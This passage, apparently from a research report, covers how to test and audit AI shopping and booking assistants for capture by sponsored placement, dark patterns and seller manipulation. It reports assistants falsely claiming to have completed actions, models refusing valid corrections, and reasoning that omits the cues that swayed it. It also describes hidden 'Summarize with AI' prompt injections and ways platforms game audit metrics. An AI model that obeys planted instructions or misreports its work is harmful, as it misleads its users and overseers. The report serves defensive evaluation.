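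It is safer to calculate the surviving share by dividing the success rate under pressure by the success rate in the control. Some testers might instead pair single runs and count how many errands that succeeded in the control also succeeded under pressure, but this can mistake inconsistency for susceptibility. If Y chose at random and was right about half the time in each version, only about 48% of its control successes would survive, even though the pressure had almost no effect.

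A small Δ from a small test is weak evidence of resistance because the margin of error is wide. With 100 runs per version, assuming the runs are independent, X's drop could be anywhere from about 19 to 41 points, and Y's result could be anywhere from a 12-point gain to a 16-point drop. Estimating Y's drop to within 3 points would take about 2,100 runs of each version.

### Counting the induced failure

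A tester can also count the particular mistake that the pressure is meant to cause, such as booking C. This shows whether the failures are the kind the pressure is meant to cause, but the count also needs a control. Y books C in 20% of runs with sponsorship pressure and 18% of runs without it, a difference of only 2 percentage points.

An assistant can complete a task and still fall for a dark pattern. Cuvin and colleagues count a task as completed if the assistant reaches the goal, whatever else ends up in the order, and separately record whether the dark pattern took effect. On the generated tasks, people completed 81% and fell for the pattern in 31% of attempts. These figures add up to 112%, so people did both in at least 12% of attempts, perhaps by buying the right flowers with a vase they hadn't asked for. Scoring by completion alone would count only 19% of attempts as failures, although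 the pattern worked in 31%.

Money diverted gives more weight to costlier mistakes, and it suits regulators, who often have to estimate the harm a practice does. In the example, each extra booking of C costs $55. Testers can't simply compare the total price paid in the two versions, because Flight A costs $310, and each booking of A would count as a $30 saving for a user who wanted a nonstop flight and didn't get one. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their graded score by giving zero to any purchase that breaks a requirement, however cheap it is. Money diverted also doesn't measure the harm from a leaked passport number.

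### Adding it all up

A weighted total combines several measures into one. The first version of SovereignPA-Bench, whose results Liu has withdrawn, used

SovScore = Σ *wᵢMᵢ* − Σ *λⱼRⱼ*.

Each *Mᵢ* is something good, such as reaching an agreement, matching the user's preferences, relying on evidence or leaving a record others can audit. Each *Rⱼ* is a risk, such as a privacy leak, a breach of consent, conceding too much, manipulation capture or needless questions. The weights *wᵢ* and *λⱼ* reflect how much the tester cares about each.

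The last two rows of the table above are small totals of this kind. X wins if a booking of C counts as much as a correct booking, and Y wins if it counts twice as much. The ranking flips at a weight of 1.5, and the runs cannot show which weight is right. Totals also let good results in one area make up for bad results in another, so an assistant could offset a captured booking by keeping an excellent log. Liu called the first version's total a reporting index that should not be read as a measure of what users want in general, and published its components alongside it.

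Liu's second version counts a run as a success only if the assistant makes the right choice, gets the extras right, shares nothing it shouldn't, stays within its authority and reports honestly. It needs no weights, and nothing can offset a breach. The disadvantage is that once a run has failed, further failures don't change its score. When the booking site added two "recommended" form fields, the share of runs in which assistants sent an unnecessary detail rose by about 56 points, but the breach-free share fell by only 14. Most of the runs that newly overshared must already have been failing for some other reason, so the 14-point drop alone badly understates the form's effect.

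No single number is enough to answer every question, so testers should publish at least *R*(*E*₀), *R*(*E*) and the rate of the induced failure in both versions. Readers can compute most of the other measures from these.

### Asking too many questions

An assistant can avoid many mistakes by asking its user about everything, but that would defeat the purpose of delegating. Liu therefore counts *burden*, the number of unnecessary questions per errand. In these tests, a question is necessary when the request is ambiguous, when the service needs a detail that the user wanted to be consulted about, or when the price is above the user's ask-first amount. An assistant gets credit for each necessary question once, and repeating it adds to the burden.

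To check that the scoring works, Liu wrote simple rule-based programs, each with a known behaviour, and ran them through the same errands.

| Reference program | Breach-free control runs | Unnecessary questions per errand | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100% | 0 | Nowhere |
| Ask-always | 100% | 2.12 | Nowhere |
| No-ask | 53% | 0 | Wherever a question is necessary |
| Stale-follower | 100% | 0.01 | 0% when its memory is out of date |
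| Overshare | 100% | 0 | 12% when the form asks for too much |
| Naive | 0% | 0 | Everywhere |

The careful program shows that every errand can be done without bothering the user needlessly. The flawed programs show that the test detects its intended fault and little else. For example, the oversharing program fails only on the form with extra fields. It passes 12% of those runs because those errands have no suitable option, so it submits no form.

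The ask-always program has the same perfect success rate as the careful program, but it interrupts the user twice per errand for no reason. Burden on the user therefore needs its own column.

A language model can ask fewer unnecessary questions and still have more breach-free runs. Gemma 4 26B had 40% breach-free runs with 0.06 unnecessary questions per errand, while Qwen3.5-9B had 23% with 0.68. Qwen also asked only 35% of the necessary questions, compared with 45% for Gemma. When Liu told Qwen to ask whenever it was unsure, its unnecessary questions rose to 0.96 per errand, but it still asked only 35% of the necessary ones. Telling the models not to bother the user lowered the breach-free share by about 4 points for both.

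Burden counts all interruptions equally, although a question at midnight is more disruptive than one during a conversation about the trip. Liu's simulated user also never gets tired and always answers correctly. A real user who has answered ten pointless questions may approve the eleventh without reading it, so a burden that seems only annoying in the test could lead to worse bookings in practice.

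### Yielding when the other side is right

Sellers and platforms sometimes send corrections that an assistant should accept. If a travel agent writes that flight B has sold out, the message may be true or invented. A test that includes only invented messages would give full marks to an assistant that ignores every message, including true ones. Assistants do show this fault, called over-resistance. Li and Shi found that several of the most secretive models in PrincipalBench also refused their own users.

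To detect it, the tester needs cases of both kinds and two rates: *H*, how often the assistant yields to valid corrections, and *F*, how often it yields to manipulation. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines them into

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1.

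The theory assumes that each message gives the assistant some degree of conviction that the other side is right. Valid corrections produce more conviction on average than manipulation does, but the two bell curves overlap. The assistant yields when its conviction passes a threshold. *d′* is the distance between the centres of the curves, so a higher value means that the assistant is better at telling the cases apart. The threshold's position is the *bias*,

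*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A negative *c* means that the assistant yields readily, and a positive *c* means that it is reluctant.

| Assistant | Yields to valid corrections | Yields to manipulation | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 30% | 0.84 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Strict | 30% | 5% | −0.52 − (−1.64) ≈ 1.12 | 1.08 |

A test of manipulation alone would rank the strict assistant far ahead, because it yields to manipulation one-sixth as often as the lenient one. But it does this mainly by being reluctant to yield at all, so it rejects most valid corrections too. If the lenient assistant raised its threshold until it also yielded to only 5% of manipulation, it would still accept about 39% of valid corrections, compared with the strict assistant's 30%.

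Subtracting the percentages can rank assistants differently than *d′* does. An assistant that yields to 60% of valid corrections and 45% of manipulation has a gap of 15 points and a *d′* of 0.38. One that yields to 99% and 90% has a gap of 9 points and a *d′* of 1.04. *d′* gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, where moving a rate by a few points takes a larger shift in the evidence.

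An assistant with a higher *d′* can still make more mistakes, depending on how many messages are honest. If 90 of 100 messages are honest, the lenient assistant makes 21 mistakes and the strict one about 64. If only 10 are honest, the lenient assistant makes 29 and the strict one about 12. At these error rates, the strict assistant makes fewer mistakes when fewer than a third of the messages are honest. A user who deals mainly with scammers could reasonably prefer it, though raising the lenient assistant's threshold would work even better.

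The test must also let the assistant find evidence that distinguishes true messages from invented ones, for example by reloading B's page to see whether seats remain. Without such evidence, every assistant will have a *d′* of about zero, however good it is, and the score will reflect only the test's design.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to when a model should act at all, counting an action as a hit if the model should have acted and as a false alarm if it shouldn't have. Burden could be scored similarly, with needless questions as false alarms, but that would require counting the times an assistant could have asked and rightly didn't. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models can be equally good at telling cases apart and still have very different thresholds, so they need different remedies. A prompt may be enough to move a threshold, but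 improving a model's ability to tell cases apart probably takes better information or training.

### Seven models under challenge

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, October 2026) measured *d′* directly in GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, three sizes of Ministral 3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 1,860 exam questions four times each, in subjects such as law, health, science and mathematics. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered the same way every time, then split them into a set it got right and a set it got wrong, with up to 150 questions in each.

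A simulated user then challenged the answer, pushing for a wrong answer when the model was right and for the right answer when it was wrong. The wording was otherwise the same. The user disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook, but never gave an argument. In a neutral control, the user only asked the model to double-check.

| Models | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | *d′* |
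|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | At most 25% | Less often than the others | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3 (3B, 8B and 14B) | 53–81% | At least 79% | Below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55–97% | At least 79% | Below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96–100% | 96–100% | Too close to the ceiling to estimate |

Llama accepted the most corrections of the seven models, but it agreed with almost anyone, so that measure alone would make it seem more open-minded than it was. Under the neutral request, though, it changed a right answer in only 4% of conversations. The GPT-6 models corrected themselves less often than the others but were much better at telling when they should.

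Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more willing to yield than plain disagreement did, and it made four of them worse at discriminating. The models couldn't open the book, so a citation gave them little to check. Stronger wording mostly didn't make models more willing to yield, and it made the GPT-6 models yield less.

Basta and colleagues also tried a defence, an instruction to change an answer only if re-examining the question or a checkable fact supported the change. With it, Llama's rate of giving in to a wrong user who claimed expertise fell from 97% to 11%, but its rate of accepting valid corrections from a user who made the same claim fell from 99% to 38%. A test that measured only the first rate would miss the second drop. GPT-6 Luna also became more reluctant in both cases and no better at telling valid corrections from wrong ones, so the instruction mostly raised the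 models' threshold for changing an answer.

The second part of the study is closer to an assistant's work. The model acted as a customer-support agent that was allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had confirmed the customer's identity. In this report's terms, the company was the user and the customer was the counterparty. Five models never made or claimed the change without valid verification, in 960 conversations each, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. Llama, which had given up nearly every right answer, was one of them. Ministral 8B made unverified changes in only 1.3% of conversations, but it refused half of the verified customers and falsely told another fifth that it had made the change.

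So yielding in an argument did not predict yielding in an action. One likely reason is that the support agent had a clear rule and a trusted message saying whether the condition was met, while the exam questions had nothing comparable. An assistant comparing flights is in between, because it has the user's rule but must check most facts on pages someone else wrote.

The *d′* values should be read with some caution. Part of *d′* may reflect the questions, because a model's right and wrong answers come from different questions and the ones it got wrong are probably harder for it. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, and a model might recognise a real title from its training. The researchers also didn't test the assumption that both bell curves have the same width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* recommends fitting a version of the theory that lets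 the widths differ.

The formula for *d′* also gives no finite value when either rate is 0% or 100%, because *z* is infinite at both. Basta and colleagues apply a standard correction that keeps rates away from these extremes, in effect by adding half a yes and half a no to the count. The result then depends on the size of the test. An assistant that accepts 80% of valid corrections and never gives in to manipulation gets a *d′* of about 2.8 with 20 cases of each kind and 3.4 with 100, although it behaves the same way in both.

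### Why benchmarks disagree

Benchmarks can produce conflicting results even when testers score carefully. Sponsored placement alone lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success in CAVEAT by 36.7 points, but changed its breach-free share in SovereignPA-Bench by 0 ± 2 points, a gap too large to be chance. Larger models also did better in both benchmarks but worse in DECEPTICON.

| | CAVEAT | SovereignPA-Bench | DECEPTICON |
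|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Limits and preferences that only one product satisfies best | A booking, plus a standing rule to take the cheapest suitable option | A simple errand, such as buying a bouquet for under $30 |
| Choice | About 70 products, or 2,112 | Six options | Small generated sites and saved real pages |
| Pressure | Truthful steering, with up to eight mechanisms together | One change at a time, sometimes with false claims | One dark pattern per task, often deceptive |
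| Models | Five model families, mostly from 2026, and older GPT models | 17 open-weight models, with little or no reasoning | Six agents on models from 2024 and 2025 |
| Failure | Any purchase but the best one | Any breach of the user's instructions | The pattern takes effect |
| Larger models | Better | Better | Worse |

Liu suggests that sponsorship may have had little effect because the user states a simple decision rule, but calls this a hypothesis because the study never varied the rule. A model told to take the cheapest suitable option can compare six prices and ignore the label. However, CAVEAT's requests are also precise. For example, a request for the cheapest laptop that meets a limit leaves little room for a label to matter. The rule may help, but it probably isn't the whole explanation.

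Catalogue size seems to matter more. In CAVEAT, a sponsored slot does harm mainly by ending the assistant's search early, and an assistant that can already see all six options on Liu's booking site doesn't need to search. CAVEAT provides some evidence for this. When steered, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort usually bought the best product from a catalogue of about 70 but never from one of 2,112. But that comparison doesn't isolate sponsorship or go as low as six products. Neither study ran a direct test, which would put six products in CAVEAT's shop or 70 flights on Liu's booking site.

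The cues and the models also differ, though probably not in a way that explains the gap. Liu's label includes the false claim "Best match for you", which should sway a model more than an honest label, unless models have learned to discount such phrases. Liu's models are mostly small, and in CAVEAT weaker models usually resisted steering less. These explanations are also untested.

The disagreement over model size may come partly from how resistance is measured. Li and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-5.6 with steering on, and their results look quite different depending on the measure used.

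| GPT-5.6 model, low effort | Bought the best product | Bought a promoted product |
|---|---|---|
| Luna (smallest) | 0% | 13.3% |
| Terra | 11.7% | 75.0% |
| Sol (largest) | 51.7% | 38.3% |

Each larger model does better when scored by purchases of the best product, but Terra looks much worse than Luna when scored by purchases of the promoted product, which is closer to how Cuvin and colleagues count. Liu's data show the same rise and fall with model size. Qwen3.5 models obeyed a planted review in 7% of runs at 0.8B, then in 21%, 54%, 36% and 17% as the size rose to 27B. The 35B model is an exception at 36%, though it uses only a small part of its parameters at a time. For Gemma 4, the rate rose from 36% to 56% and then fell to 5% for the largest model.

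A plausible interpretation is that the smallest models are too confused to follow a lure, medium ones are capable enough to follow it, and the largest ones begin to recognize it. A benchmark that covers only small and medium models would then show more capable models being manipulated more often. Nobody has tested this interpretation across the three benchmarks.

Ersoy and colleagues saw weak agents on their own test sites fail before the lure reached them. That explanation doesn't fit the main comparison in DECEPTICON, by Cuvin and colleagues, where every agent completed at least 98.7% of the control tasks. The comparison also shows little effect of model size. Dark patterns worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 75.6% of attempts and on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in 74.0%, a difference well within the margin of error, and they worked slightly less often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o. The finding that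 larger models are more susceptible rests mainly on separate tests of model size and reasoning.

The models' generation could matter too. In CAVEAT, the nano, mini and full-size versions of GPT-5 all bought the best product in 0% of steered runs, so size didn't help in that generation, but it began to help with the 2026 models. Cuvin and colleagues tested older models, so their result may apply only to earlier generations.

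A related study gives another reason not to expect one ranking to hold in every setting. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, measured how often six models manipulated others, in settings that included bargaining, debate and sales. They ranked the models by manipulation rate in each of five settings and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.055, and the model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. With only six models, any single correlation could be due to chance, but a strong general tendency to manipulate should still have produced a clearly positive average. These models were doing the manipulating, so the result doesn't show that resistance varies as much, but it makes it risky to assume that an assistant that resists manipulation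 in a shop will also resist it in a negotiation.

### Rules and model judges

Researchers also need a way to decide whether each run succeeded. Li and colleagues check only whether the order record contains the right product in the right configuration. Ersoy and colleagues give every clickable element on their test sites a permanent identifier, and a program searches the action log for entries showing a completed task or a triggered pattern. Rule-based checks like these are cheap to run and give the same answer every time, and anyone can inspect them.

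Rules are harder to write when the evidence is in ordinary language. Liu's program detects a leaked birth date by looking for 13 formats. It detects a leaked health condition by looking for keywords specific to that condition, so it might miss an assistant that described the symptoms in other words. Rules can also flag too much. Maier and colleagues' phrase search could not distinguish a recommendation of payday loans from a warning about them. Liu guards against false positives by confirming that neither the site's own pages nor typical booking text triggers the leak detector.

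Model judges can interpret wording that fixed rules don't cover, which makes them useful for scoring negotiations and conversations. Basta and colleagues use both a program and a model judge. The program compares the final answer with the original one, and the judge, which comes from a model family outside the test, handles only the unclear replies, without seeing what kind of pressure the user applied. The judge can be trusted more on some questions than others. When three people independently labelled a sample of cases, they agreed closely on whether a model had conceded (a kappa of 0.91) but much less on how it explained its change of mind (0.47), so the researchers treat their results about explanations as less reliable.

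A comparison with a control can still be useful when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of correct bookings and wrongly passes 10% of incorrect ones, both in the control and under pressure. X's measured success would be 86.5% in the control and 61% under pressure, so Δ would shrink from 30 points to 25.5 but still be easy to detect.

A judge can distort the score by making different mistakes in the two versions. Runs under pressure tend to be longer, with more pop-ups, more checking and more talk of sponsorship. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) predicts that a longer record of an AI system's steps will make a model reviewing its work more likely to reject it, even when the work is correct, though not necessarily worse at telling correct work from faulty work. If a judge were accurate in the control but rejected one in ten of Y's correct bookings under pressure, Y's drop would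 grow from 2 points to about 7, with no change in what Y did. Testers can look for this by having people check a sample of verdicts from each version separately, since one accuracy figure for both versions would hide the difference.

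## Detecting capture in deployed assistants

Laboratory testers know which option is best and can rerun the task without the pressure. A traveller whose deployed assistant books flight C has only one booking and one receipt. The site may list hundreds of flights at prices that change by the hour, so the traveller may never learn that flight B existed.

Purchases are also hard to interpret in aggregate because users want different things. If an assistant books C for 30% of travellers, some of them may have asked for highly rated airlines. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows that one remark about the user can greatly change what an agent buys. Shopping agents that were told the user highly valued expert recommendations chose the recommended product almost every time and mostly stopped responding to price and ratings. When agents were told the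 user distrusted experts, the recommendation had almost no effect. An auditor who saw only the purchases could not tell whether an assistant was captured or following its user's wishes.

### Experiments that need no right answer

An auditor who doesn't know which product is best can still find out whether something irrelevant affects the choice. If the auditor shuffles the products on a page at random, a product's position is unrelated to its quality, so any extra sales in the top row must come from the position.

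*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tests shopping assistants in ACES, a mock shop first released in August 2025. Each page shows eight products from one category, such as mousepads or toothpaste, in two rows of four. The researchers generated 500 pages per category, shuffling the products' positions, attaching "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and low-stock tags at random, and varying prices, ratings and review counts. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each bought one product for a user who had stated no requirements.

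The researchers then fitted a *conditional logit*, a standard model of choice in economics. It gives each listing a score,

*U* = β(position) + β(tags) + β(price) × ln(price) + β(rating) × rating + β(reviews) × ln(reviews) + θ,

where θ is the appeal of the product itself. The chance of buying a listing is e^*U* divided by the sum of e^*U* over all eight listings. Because the features varied at random, each β estimates how much that feature changes the choice. The table shows what happens to a product that starts with a 10% chance of being the one bought. The rows for position follow from the published coefficients.

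| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag, same position | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Sponsored" tag and move to top row | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models bought a product less often when it carried a sponsored tag. But a sponsor usually buys the top row along with the tag, and being there increased purchases by more than the tag reduced them, though only narrowly for Gemini. An audit that tested only the tag would wrongly conclude that advertising makes assistants less likely to buy a product.

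Auditors can also express these effects as money. Raising a price by a factor *k* lowers the score by |β(price)| × ln *k*, so a feature can offset a price premium of

e^(β(feature) / |β(price)|) − 1.

Moving to the top row offsets a price premium of about 113% for Claude Sonnet 4, 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini. Flight C costs 16% more than B, so even Gemini's weaker preference would roughly cancel the difference. This assumes that the models choose flights as they choose mousepads and that the user hasn't asked for the cheapest flight. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to prioritise price, the models became much more sensitive to it, but some position bias remained.

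*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) audits sellers' marketing cues in the same unit but warns against using it to rank assistants. A model that gives little weight to price will seem to value every cue highly, because a large premium hardly affects its choice. The October 2026 audit also found a strong tendency to choose the first option, so position bias did not disappear with the 2025 models.

Cherep and colleagues tested 17 models on a copy of an online shop. Their software, ABxLab, rewrites web pages before the agent sees them. Each agent had two product pages open and had to put one product in the cart. The researchers added one of ten sales lines to the first product, the second or neither. One line claimed that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. With 50 product pairs, this made 1,500 set-ups. They repeated these with products matched on rating, and then with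 products matched on both rating and price.

When the products had the same rating and price, a sales line raised the chance of a purchase by roughly 10 to 60 percentage points for 14 of the 17 models. The line about Wirecutter had the largest effect. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought whichever product it saw first.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but the evidence for sales lines is weaker. Thirty people saw the original pairs, where ratings and prices differed, and a sales line moved their choices by 9.9 points. On the same pairs, nine of the 17 models moved less than people and eight moved more. The biggest effects on models came from pairs with equal ratings and prices, which the people never saw.

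A feature can have a large effect on an assistant's choice without making that choice a mistake. If two products match on price and rating, a reputable reviewer's recommendation may be the only useful information left, and following it could serve the user well. These experiments show that a feature influences the choice, but not that the choice goes against the user's interest, which capture also requires.

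Auditors can partly solve this problem by testing assistants on options that any user would rank the same way. Allouah and colleagues offered identical products at different prices, so the cheapest was right for everyone. GPT-4.1 still failed to choose it about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. On real sites, an auditor could find two sellers offering the same flight at different prices, then record how often the assistant books the more expensive one and whether that seller pays for placement.

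Results like these also go out of date. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top row. Auditors therefore need to name the exact version they tested and repeat the audit after each update. Telling a model to ignore position didn't help much, and the bias persisted when the model received a plain ranked list instead of a web page.

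### Repeating the request without the pressure

A mock shop shows how an assistant can behave, but to find out whether a particular site influenced it, an auditor has to run the same request on that site with and without the pressure. Software like ABxLab could delete the sponsored slot from a live page and leave the rest unchanged.

This works only if the auditor controls the assistant's connection to the site, as when the assistant runs on the auditor's own laptop. OpenAI's dots work in their own cloud browser, so an outside auditor can't edit the pages the dots read. Outside auditors would instead have to compare days when a sponsor was paying with days when it wasn't, and prices and seat availability would also have changed in between.

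Auditors also need to know how much an assistant's choices vary without any change in pressure. For Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, a reporter saved the first 20 results for "coffee beans" and gave the same list to three Claude models 50 times each. Opus 5 picked the medium roast 48 times, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews. The three models did not all agree in any of six such searches, so a user who switched models could get a different product even if no seller had changed anything.

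The same model can also respond differently to the same request. In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time when product positions were shuffled between runs. At that rate, an assistant given the request twice would buy the Fitbit exactly once in about half of cases. A different purchase the second time is therefore weak evidence that anyone influenced it.

*Corrupting Ties* (2026), which studies how bias spreads among groups of AI agents, deals with this problem by comparing changes against a *stochastic reference*, the amount of variation expected from randomness alone. It sorts agents' responses into four types: insensitive, changing decisions in no particular direction, adopting the bias, and moving against it.

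Assistants X and Y from the earlier scoring example show how this could work with flights. The sponsored slot for C cut X's bookings of B from 90 to 60 per 100 runs, and Y's from 50 to 48. The table compares random pairs of runs and groups all results other than B or C into one outcome.

| | Two control runs differ | A control run and a sponsored run differ | Extra bookings of C per 100 runs | Type |
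|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18% | 44% | 26 | Adopts the bias |
| Y | 62% | 62% | 2 | Insensitive |

Y changes its answer constantly, but no more often with the slot than without it. X is consistent until the slot appears, and most of its changes favour the sponsor. These calculations don't require knowing that B is the right answer, so an auditor could run them on a real site where nobody knows the best flight.

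Smaller effects take more runs to detect. At the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), an auditor would need about 30 runs of each version to detect X's 30-point drop, and nearly 700 to detect a drop from 90% to 85%. A user can't make that many requests for one trip, but a provider or consumer organisation could if it stopped each run before payment.

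Tests should also use the same product that consumers use. According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, most earlier research used questions the researchers wrote themselves and queried the models through developer interfaces instead of consumer apps. A consumer app may have instructions, memory, shopping tools and commercial arrangements that the bare model lacks.

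### Receipts, logs and reports

Most users will never run an experiment, but they do have records such as receipts, which prove what the assistant bought and at what price. According to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, the startup founder Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. Heyneman would not have approved the purchase, but nothing in the report suggests that the seller steered the agent. The founder of Tasklet, which makes the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions.

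American Express has announced that it will protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by AI agents' errors. This protection would suit a case like Heyneman's better than a booking of flight C, because C is nonstop and within the budget, and the customer would have to argue that booking it was still an error.

A log of the assistant's steps can be more useful because it records which facts the assistant looked up. Wadi and Ma tested eight models in Tool-Lab, a simulated shop where models must request each fact separately, according to Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*. In one experiment, the models chose between packages of coffee. When the goal was vague, they chose the lowest unit price in 89% of sessions if lookups were free and in 29% if each lookup carried a simulated cost of $10. The logs help explain the drop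 because they show that the models often didn't look up the package weight, which is needed to calculate a unit price.

When the goal clearly specified the lowest price per weight, the figures were 94% and 83%, so precise instructions prevented most of the damage. The findings come from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Real shops don't charge $10 to view a weight, but sites can make information harder to get in other ways, such as by spreading it over several pages.

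In the flight example, a log might show that the assistant opened C's page and never opened B's. This would show that it didn't compare them properly, but not whether the site's layout caused the omission or the assistant is always careless. The log would also omit anything the site didn't send. If the site never displayed B, the auditor would need a separate record of the available flights, collected at the time.

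The assistant's own report is the weakest of these records. Some of Liu's models told users that a subscription was cancelled when it was still active. A receipt or account page can expose that kind of false report, but it won't show that a truthful report left out a cheaper flight.

### Reasoning that doesn't mention the cue

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Allouah and colleagues required their shopping agents to explain each choice. An auditor might search this text for words such as "sponsored" or "top result" to see what influenced the assistant.

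If a model writes that it chose C because of the label "Best match for you", the auditor has good reason to rerun the errand without the label. If the model doesn't mention the label, the auditor learns much less, because a model can be influenced by something it leaves out. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) examined this by putting hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. These are older models and the questions weren't about shopping, so the rates may not apply to current assistants.

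The example still shows that an assistant's silence about the slot is only weak evidence that the slot had no effect. Suppose an auditor thinks there's an even chance that the slot changed a booking. Suppose also that the assistant mentions the slot in 25% of the cases where it mattered and never otherwise. If the written reasoning doesn't mention the slot, the auditor's estimate should fall only from 50% to about 43%.

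A stated reason can also sound sensible without being the real cause. Opus 5 explained its choice of coffee by writing that "a medium roast is the safest crowd-pleaser" when the user has stated no preferences. That may well be the real reason, and an auditor could check by reversing the list. The model should pick the same coffee again if the roast decided the choice, and a different one if position did.

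Using an assistant's written reasoning as evidence could also make that reasoning less reliable. If a provider trained its assistant never to mention sponsorship in its reasoning, the records would show fewer signs of capture, but the assistant might still book the same sponsored flights.

### What automated monitors can catch

A large provider handles too many errands for people to read every log, so it needs software to find the suspicious logs. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people try to make a simulated shopping assistant fail. After each conversation, an automated detector reads the full transcript. The software also suggests shoppers to impersonate and failures to look for, including manipulation, bias, privacy breaches and violations of the user's requirements.

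Reading the whole transcript helps because a problem may be visible only across several steps. For example, a monitor could notice that the assistant saw flight B at $340 on the first page and later told the user that flight C was the cheapest nonstop. It could also notice an unnecessary passport number in a form. But the monitor can't observe what the assistant would have done without the sponsored slot.

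Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms when capture is rare. Suppose it flags 90% of captured errands and 5% of the others, and that 20 of 1,000 errands involve capture. It would flag 18 captured errands and 49 others, so only 27% of its alarms would be correct. A provider could not treat each alarm as proof, but it could use the alarms to choose which errands to rerun with a control.

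If the provider knows the monitor's error rates, it can also correct the total. In the example, the monitor flags 6.7% of errands, and the true share is

(6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%.

The correction is sensitive to mistakes in the error rates. If the false-alarm rate were really 6%, the same calculation would give 0.8%. The provider could measure the error rates by mixing in test errands to which it has added the pressure itself, along with controls. It would have to repeat the measurement as sellers changed their tactics, because a monitor that detects fake reviews may miss paid rankings.

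### Planted text and its effects

Businesses have already tried to influence deployed assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described companies that had hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button sent the user's assistant a request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in the future. If the assistant stored that instruction, it could affect later tasks on other sites.

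Finding planted instructions proves that someone tried to manipulate an assistant. Showing that the instructions harmed users would require evidence that the assistant stored the text, that its recommendation changed, that a user acted on the recommendation, and that the user was worse off as a result. A provider's logs could contain some of this evidence, but a list of web pages with hidden instructions doesn't.

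Sellers can also influence assistants without hidden instructions. *Generative engine optimisation* means writing web content so that AI systems are more likely to cite or recommend it. *SafeGEO* (2026) studies its risks using 600 shopping cases in six product categories, such as baby monitors and air purifiers. In each case, a good recommendation depends on checking particular facts. The cases have many versions, 40,800 rows in all, but the user's request stays the same across versions of a case. The products and sellers have invented names, so a model can't rely on what it learned about a brand during training.

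Allouah and colleagues had a seller's AI agent rewrite one product's description to appeal to the assistant, with instructions not to invent features. They ran 200 trials before the change and 200 after it, shuffling the page the same way in both sets. In three-quarters of the combinations of product category and model, sales didn't change significantly. But the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone cover.

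These results show that text can change an assistant's choice, but the simulated user had no preferences, so there is no way to tell whether the new choice was worse. Evidence from people is harder to get, but *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* reports two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. The sponsored e-books were chosen at random, and people selected them much more often when an AI system actively promoted them in conversation than when they had ordinary search placements.

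Participants could also keep the book or take $1 instead. If the conversation had pushed people toward books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar, but the researchers found no significant difference. This doesn't prove that the promotion was harmless, since a person may keep a mediocre book worth slightly more than $1 to them. Still, it is a reason not to treat every extra sponsored sale as a loss to the buyer.

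### How a platform could pass an audit and keep steering

Once a regulator announces what it will measure, a platform can improve its score without changing what happens to users. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses this problem for social media recommendation systems, where regulators increasingly treat safety scores as evidence of compliance. The argument also applies to shopping sites.

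Suppose a regulator uses a program that scores each listing from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles paid promotion, and passes a site if its average score is at most 0.20. A paid slot marked "Sponsored" scores 0.85. The same slot restyled as "Traveller favourite" scores 0.10. A site could show every visitor only restyled paid slots and pass with an average of 0.10.

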